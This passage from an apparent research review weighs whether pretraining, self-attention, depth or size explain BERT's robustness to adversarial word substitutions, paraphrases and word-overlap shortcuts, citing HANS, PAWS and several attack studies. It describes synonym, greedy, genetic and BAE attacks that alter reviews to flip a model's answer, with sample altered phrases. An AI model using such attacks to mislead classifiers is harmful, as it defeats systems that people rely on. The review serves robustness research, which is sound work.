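| Random word | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Synonym list | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Word with most attention | 62 | 35 | 17 |
| Greedy, any word | 79 | 53 | 52 |
| Greedy, constrained | 78 | 53 | 50 |

Pretraining seems to have mattered for synonyms, where it was associated with a fall from 15% to 6%. It seems to have made little difference under the greedy search, where most of BERT's advantage was already present in the model without pretraining.

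With 100 reviews, though, these differences are uncertain. The standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ is about

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100 )

For 15% and 6% this gives 4.3 points, so the true benefit of pretraining against synonyms could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. For 53% and 50% it gives 7.1 points, and a range from 11 points worse to 17 points better. The two ranges overlap so much that the experiment can't establish that pretraining helped more against one attack than the other. (The formula assumes separate samples. Because the models shared the same reviews, the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller.)

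There is still good reason to expect such a pattern. Pretraining can teach a network that two synonyms are nearly interchangeable, but the greedy attack isn't limited to synonyms. It changed "truly enjoyed my visit" to "truly jammed my visit", and "absolutely great!" to "absolutely great soluble!" Pretraining would not necessarily lead a model to treat "enjoyed" and "jammed" alike, so the greedy results are poor evidence about robustness to paraphrase.

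The unpretrained model also had only three layers, because Hsieh and colleagues thought the training data was too limited for more. The smaller standard BERT has twelve, so the difference between the last two columns combines the effects of pretraining and depth.

Crowdworkers also labeled the sentiment of texts from the constrained attack. They gave the original label 52.1% of the time for texts aimed at the LSTM and 68.8% for those aimed at BERT. Guessing between the two possible labels would score 50%, so many of the LSTM's supposed errors may have been reasonable responses to reviews whose meaning had changed.

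A rough correction is to multiply each success rate by the share of labels that stayed the same. This gives 41% for the LSTM (78% × 0.521) and 34% for BERT (50% × 0.688), which shrinks the gap from 28 points to about 6. The correction is rough because workers also mislabel ordinary reviews, and the study didn't measure how often. It can't be applied to the unpretrained model because nobody judged that model's altered texts.

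The constraint may explain why the LSTM's texts were worse, because it measured similarity using the attacked model's own representations, and the LSTM's apparently captured meaning less well. Hsieh and colleagues treated this as an advantage of BERT, but it also means the two models did not face equally strict attacks.

The MNLI experiment did not include the unpretrained model because that model could not reach a satisfactory accuracy. The synonym attack succeeded on 63% of inputs against the LSTM and 56% against BERT, a small difference for a sample of this size.

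### Does self-attention help by itself?

Hsieh and colleagues credited much of the robustness to self-attention and offered a mathematical argument for it. In a self-attention layer, the weight that word i gives to word j depends on a score

s_ij = x_iᵀ W^Q (W^K)ᵀ x_j

where the x's are word vectors and the W's are learned matrices. If an attacker changes word k by Δx, only one score in each word's list changes, by x_iᵀ W^Q (W^K)ᵀ Δx. Suppose that the word vectors are spread evenly over a unit sphere in d dimensions and that Δx is no longer than δ. Then the expected size of the change is at most

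‖W^Q‖ ‖W^K‖ δ / √d

which is small when d is large, as long as the matrices are not. In a simple recurrent network, by contrast, each state depends on the one before it, so a changed word alters every later state.

The argument is suggestive, but it bounds only the attention scores in one layer, not the model's final answer. Changing a word also changes the content that attention passes to the other words, and later layers spread the effect further. In addition, trained word vectors are not spread evenly over a sphere, and a recurrent network can learn to dampen a change as it processes the rest of the sentence. Hsieh and colleagues found that changing one word moved the representations by an average of 83% of their original length in the LSTM and 56% in BERT. Their BERT was pretrained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-attention.

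Experiments on strings of ones and zeros involve no pretraining. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared the sensitivity of untrained Transformers and LSTMs, which is how readily a network's output changes when one input symbol changes. Transformers were much less sensitive than LSTMs when weights were drawn uniformly at random, but only somewhat less sensitive with the starting weights used in practice, which gave both networks low sensitivity. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), Transformers learned a few specific functions from noisy inputs more robustly than LSTMs did.

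Low sensitivity to a change in the input is useful only when that change should not affect the answer. According to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), earlier work found that Transformers struggle to learn highly sensitive functions such as parity, which flips whenever any single bit does. Some words, such as "not", should also flip the answer. A bias towards ignoring single changes could therefore make a model handle synonyms better but negation worse.

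A later attack study, *Double Perturbation* (2021), contradicts the idea that self-attention is enough. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained an LSTM with GloVe vectors, a three-layer Transformer without pretraining, and BERT on SST-2 film reviews, then ran two existing attacks on all three: the 2018 genetic attack, which draws on a synonym list, and BAE.

| | LSTM with GloVe | Small Transformer | BERT |
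|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 81.7 | 82.1 | 92.7 |
| Genetic attack, success rate | 60.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| BAE, success rate | 68.3 | 74.3 | 61.5 |

Here the unpretrained Transformer did worse than the LSTM under both attacks, although the two were almost equally accurate without an attack. The difference was 13 points under the genetic attack, or about two standard errors with only 100 inputs, and six points under BAE, or nearly three standard errors with 872 inputs.

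The GloVe vectors could explain the reversal. *Double Perturbation* lists them for the LSTM but not for the Transformer. Without them, the Transformer would have had to learn word meanings from the labelled reviews alone. If so, the LSTM had more pretraining than the Transformer, and the order of the three models follows the amount of pretraining rather than the architecture. The Transformer also used vectors of only 64 numbers, so a larger one might have done better.

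BERT's lead over the LSTM was 19 points under the genetic attack and 7 under BAE, so BAE's use of BERT to choose replacements can't be the main reason for that lead.

The study's own attacks succeeded about equally often against each model. They first changed a few words in a review without trying to keep its meaning, then tested whether replacing one word with a synonym would change the model's answer to the new sentence. When the first step could change up to six words, the attacks found a sentence vulnerable to such a swap for 99.5% of reviews with the LSTM, 98.0% with the small Transformer and 98.7% with BERT.

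The study also included an LSTM trained to withstand replacements from a synonym list. The genetic attack succeeded against it only 24% of the time, compared with 41% against BERT. BAE, which can use words outside the list, succeeded 61.0% of the time, almost the same as its rate against BERT. Targeted training can therefore give an LSTM as much robustness to known synonyms as pretraining gave BERT.

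### LSTMs with pretraining

ELMo provides the other missing combination of architecture and pretraining, since its features come from pretrained LSTM language models. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) compared a BiLSTM with randomly initialized word vectors, an LSTM with ELMo features, and BERT. They had people reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews with as few changes as possible, for example by changing "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" and adjusting the verdict to match. The test set contained 488 reviews.

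| Accuracy, original → rewritten | 1,707 training reviews | 19,000 training reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 79.3 → 55.7 | 86.3 → 68.0 |
| LSTM with ELMo | 81.9 → 66.7 | 86.5 → 64.3 |
| BERT | 87.4 → 82.2 | 93.2 → 88.3 |

With few training reviews, adding ELMo raised the LSTM's accuracy on the rewritten reviews by 11 points. With 19,000, ELMo no longer helped: the LSTM scored 3.7 points lower with it than without it, a difference within sampling error. BERT lost only about five points on the rewritten reviews with either amount of training data. So pretraining an LSTM's input features did not reproduce BERT's advantage. The remaining possible explanations are self-attention, BERT's size, the kind and amount of its pretraining, and the reuse of its whole network on the new task.

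These rewrites change the correct answer, so they are not paraphrases. They test whether a model relies on incidental words. Kaushik and colleagues deleted every passage that the editors had changed and trained the BiLSTM on what was left of the reviews. It reached 60.2% accuracy, so the remaining words carried some information about the label. A model that relies on such words will probably also be less consistent when a paraphrase removes them, but this experiment didn't test that.

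Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, compared the LSTM-based BiDAF with ELMo features against a large BERT on SQuAD, using two kinds of edits meant to preserve the answer. One replaced 25% of the words in each passage with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, and the other paraphrased whole sentences. Both left the answer itself untouched.

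| Wrong answers | Unaltered | Words replaced | Sentences paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with ELMo | 3,732 | 5,039 | 3,737 |
| BERT Large | 1,732 | 2,981 | 1,766 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that BERT was more robust than ELMo because it made fewer errors in every condition, though they cautioned that the two models are not directly comparable. Most of that difference existed before any edit. Replacing words added nearly the same number of errors for both models, 1,307 for ELMo and 1,249 for BERT. SQuAD's development set has 10,570 questions, so ELMo lost a net 19% of its originally correct answers and BERT lost 14%, which makes BERT only moderately more robust by this measure.

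Nearest neighbours in GloVe are often bad synonyms. In one passage about physics, "microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops". Two annotators found that 65% of the sampled passages with replaced words kept their meaning, compared with 83% of the paraphrased ones.

The paraphrases added only 5 errors for ELMo and 34 for BERT, but the test was very easy because the program never paraphrased the sentence that contained the answer. When Wu and colleagues made the program avoid the five words that mattered most to the model, F1 on 1,000 questions fell from 89.96 to 84.55. They did not run this harder test on both models.

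### Pretraining and rare counterexamples

The best control for architecture and size is a copy of BERT that has not been pretrained. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compares the pretrained version of the smaller standard BERT with a version trained from random weights on only the labelled examples. It tests both on two sets of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading.

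McCoy and colleagues introduced HANS, a set of inference pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but implies it in only half of them. PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests whether models can tell if two sentences made of nearly the same words are paraphrases. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" are not. Tu and colleagues trained the models on MNLI for HANS and on Quora question pairs for PAWS, and took the results for the LSTM-based ESIM from earlier papers.

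| Accuracy | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT Base from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, pretraining raised BERT's accuracy from 49.9% to 62.5%. McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether BERT's lead over older models on these sentences came from its pretraining or its architecture. The from-scratch copy, which has the same architecture and size as BERT, did no better than ESIM, so pretraining must account for the lead. However, a model that always answers "implied" gets 50% on HANS. Both unpretrained models scored at about that level, so the test could not have detected a small benefit from self-attention.

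The gain also depended on long fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues' BERT had scored 53.8% on HANS, only four points above the from-scratch copy. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 20 rounds instead of the usual three or four. MNLI accuracy stopped improving after about three rounds, but HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth.

On PAWS, pretraining did not help. BERT scored 36.1% and the copy trained from scratch scored 40.6%, though with only 677 test pairs the difference may be partly chance. About 31% of PAWS pairs built from Quora questions are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and one that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. All the models scored much closer to 31%, which suggests that they still treated shared words as almost conclusive evidence that two sentences had the same meaning.

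To explain the difference, Tu and colleagues looked at the training data. MNLI has 727 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not imply it. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, so the two groups must have matched words differently. Perhaps the pretrained models had learned from these few counterexamples and the others had not.

They tested this by removing counterexamples and retraining. They ranked the pairs whose premise doesn't imply the hypothesis by the share of hypothesis words found in the premise, then removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest share. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, like the models trained from scratch. RoBERTa Large did slightly better. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop.

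But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. Removing that many pairs makes the shortcut much more reliable in the remaining data, so a model is more likely to adopt it.

A second removal experiment was much smaller and is more convincing. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on Quora pairs together with three inference datasets, its accuracy on PAWS rose to 45.9%. Accuracy fell to 38.2% when they removed 228 of the 364,000 Quora pairs, choosing ones that use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

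The results for different parts of HANS are also consistent with this. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples rearrange the words of the premise, and BERT's accuracy on HANS pairs of that type was 75.8%. Its accuracy was only 52.7% on pairs whose hypothesis was an unbroken string of words from the premise, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".

Tu and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps models learn from rare counterexamples but does not let them extrapolate to patterns absent from the training data. On this account, older models fail because they have seen too few counterexamples, not because they can't learn from them. McCoy and colleagues' results support this, since ESIM also performed very well on HANS after they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI.

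PAWS would then be harder because its exceptions are harder to learn from. Its sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex structure. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS.

### How much pretraining, and how large a network?

"No extrapolation" may be too strong a conclusion for models with more pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (October 2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these models with the published RoBERTa Base, which they estimated had seen about 30 billion words.

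The researchers fine-tuned each model on sentences that two rules, one grammatical and one superficial, classified equally well. For example, every positive sentence might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while no negative sentence has either. They then tested each model on sentences where the two rules disagree, to see which rule it had learned. In some runs, they added a small share of training examples that only the grammatical rule classified correctly.

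When the training data contained no counterexamples to the superficial rule, only RoBERTa Base showed a consistent preference for grammatical rules, and even it often used the superficial one. The model pretrained on 1 billion words switched to grammatical rules when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the 10,000 examples in each training set were counterexamples, or 10 to 30 sentences. Models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched.

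This is consistent with Tu and colleagues' conclusion that more pretraining reduces the number of counterexamples a model needs, and it suggests that a model sometimes needs none. When the superficial rule was whether a sentence contained "the", RoBERTa Base usually ignored it without seeing any counterexamples. However, the rules in this experiment were much simpler than real inference. Warstadt and colleagues also used smaller networks for the smaller pretraining sets, so network size may account for part of the trend.

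Most of the models could recognise the grammatical features after little pretraining when the labels were unambiguous, but a preference for using those features took billions of words to develop. This could explain why a BERT model that represented synonyms and grammar well still relied on single words after fine-tuning.

Size seems to have helped on HANS, where BERT Large scored nine points higher than BERT Base. But in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, larger models did not hold their accuracy on new text better than smaller ones. RoBERTa Base also scored higher than BERT Large on HANS with about a third of the parameters, so size was not the main limit. The likely reason is RoBERTa's extra pretraining text, but its training procedure also differed from BERT's.

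The PAWS paper tests both BERT and DIIN, a 2018 network that used static GloVe vectors and compared the two sentences word by word. DIIN had 590,000 parameters, and BERT Base has about 190 times as many.

| Accuracy on PAWS | Trained on Quora only | With 12,000 PAWS examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DIIN | 32.8 | 83.8 |
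| BERT Base | 33.5 | 85.0 |

With enough examples, DIIN nearly matched BERT, while the BiLSTM stayed below the 69% accuracy that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". The BiLSTM encoded each sentence separately, so it could not match words across the pair. On this task, an architecture that compares the sentences directly helped almost as much as BERT's size and pretraining combined. BERT still led by about five points on a measure that does not depend on a single decision threshold.

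A from-scratch control also removes both the large body of text and the training in predicting hidden words. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) separated the two by pretraining models only on the text of the task's own dataset. These models often rivalled ones pretrained on huge collections, and outperformed them on 7 of 10 datasets. Some of the benefit attributed to large-scale pretraining may therefore come from the training method. A small amount of text can evidently be enough for accuracy, but the preference for grammatical rules that Warstadt and colleagues measured appeared only at a very large scale.

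### From word overlap to paraphrase

HANS and PAWS mostly test whether a model notices a change of meaning. Keeping the same answer when only the wording changes is a different skill, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

In inference, relying on word overlap could plausibly make a model less robust to paraphrase. A model that treats shared words as evidence of implication may answer "implied" for the original pair, then change its answer when a paraphrase of the hypothesis replaces some of those words. A model that has learned not to rely on overlap should change its answers less often. If Tu and colleagues are right, pretraining would help to the extent that the training data includes pairs in which the premise implies a hypothesis with few words in common, though they did not test this.

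Their account applies less well to single synonyms. Pretraining can teach a network that "spotless" resembles "perfect" without any labelled example, so the network may not need a counterexample. The removal experiments took away evidence about when to trust word overlap but did not affect what the network knew about individual words. BERT's small advantage over its unpretrained counterpart in Hsieh and colleagues' synonym attacks fits this, though the difference in depth could also explain it.

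A fairly simple experiment would settle the matter. It would train one BERT from scratch and fine-tune a pretrained BERT on the same labelled data, then compare their flip rates on human-checked paraphrases, separately for answers that were originally right and wrong. Verma and colleagues had suitable paraphrases but no from-scratch BERT. Tu and colleagues had such a model but did not run this kind of paraphrase test. The from-scratch model's low accuracy would complicate the comparison, because it reached only 67.9% on MNLI and would probably have fewer well-founded answers to keep.
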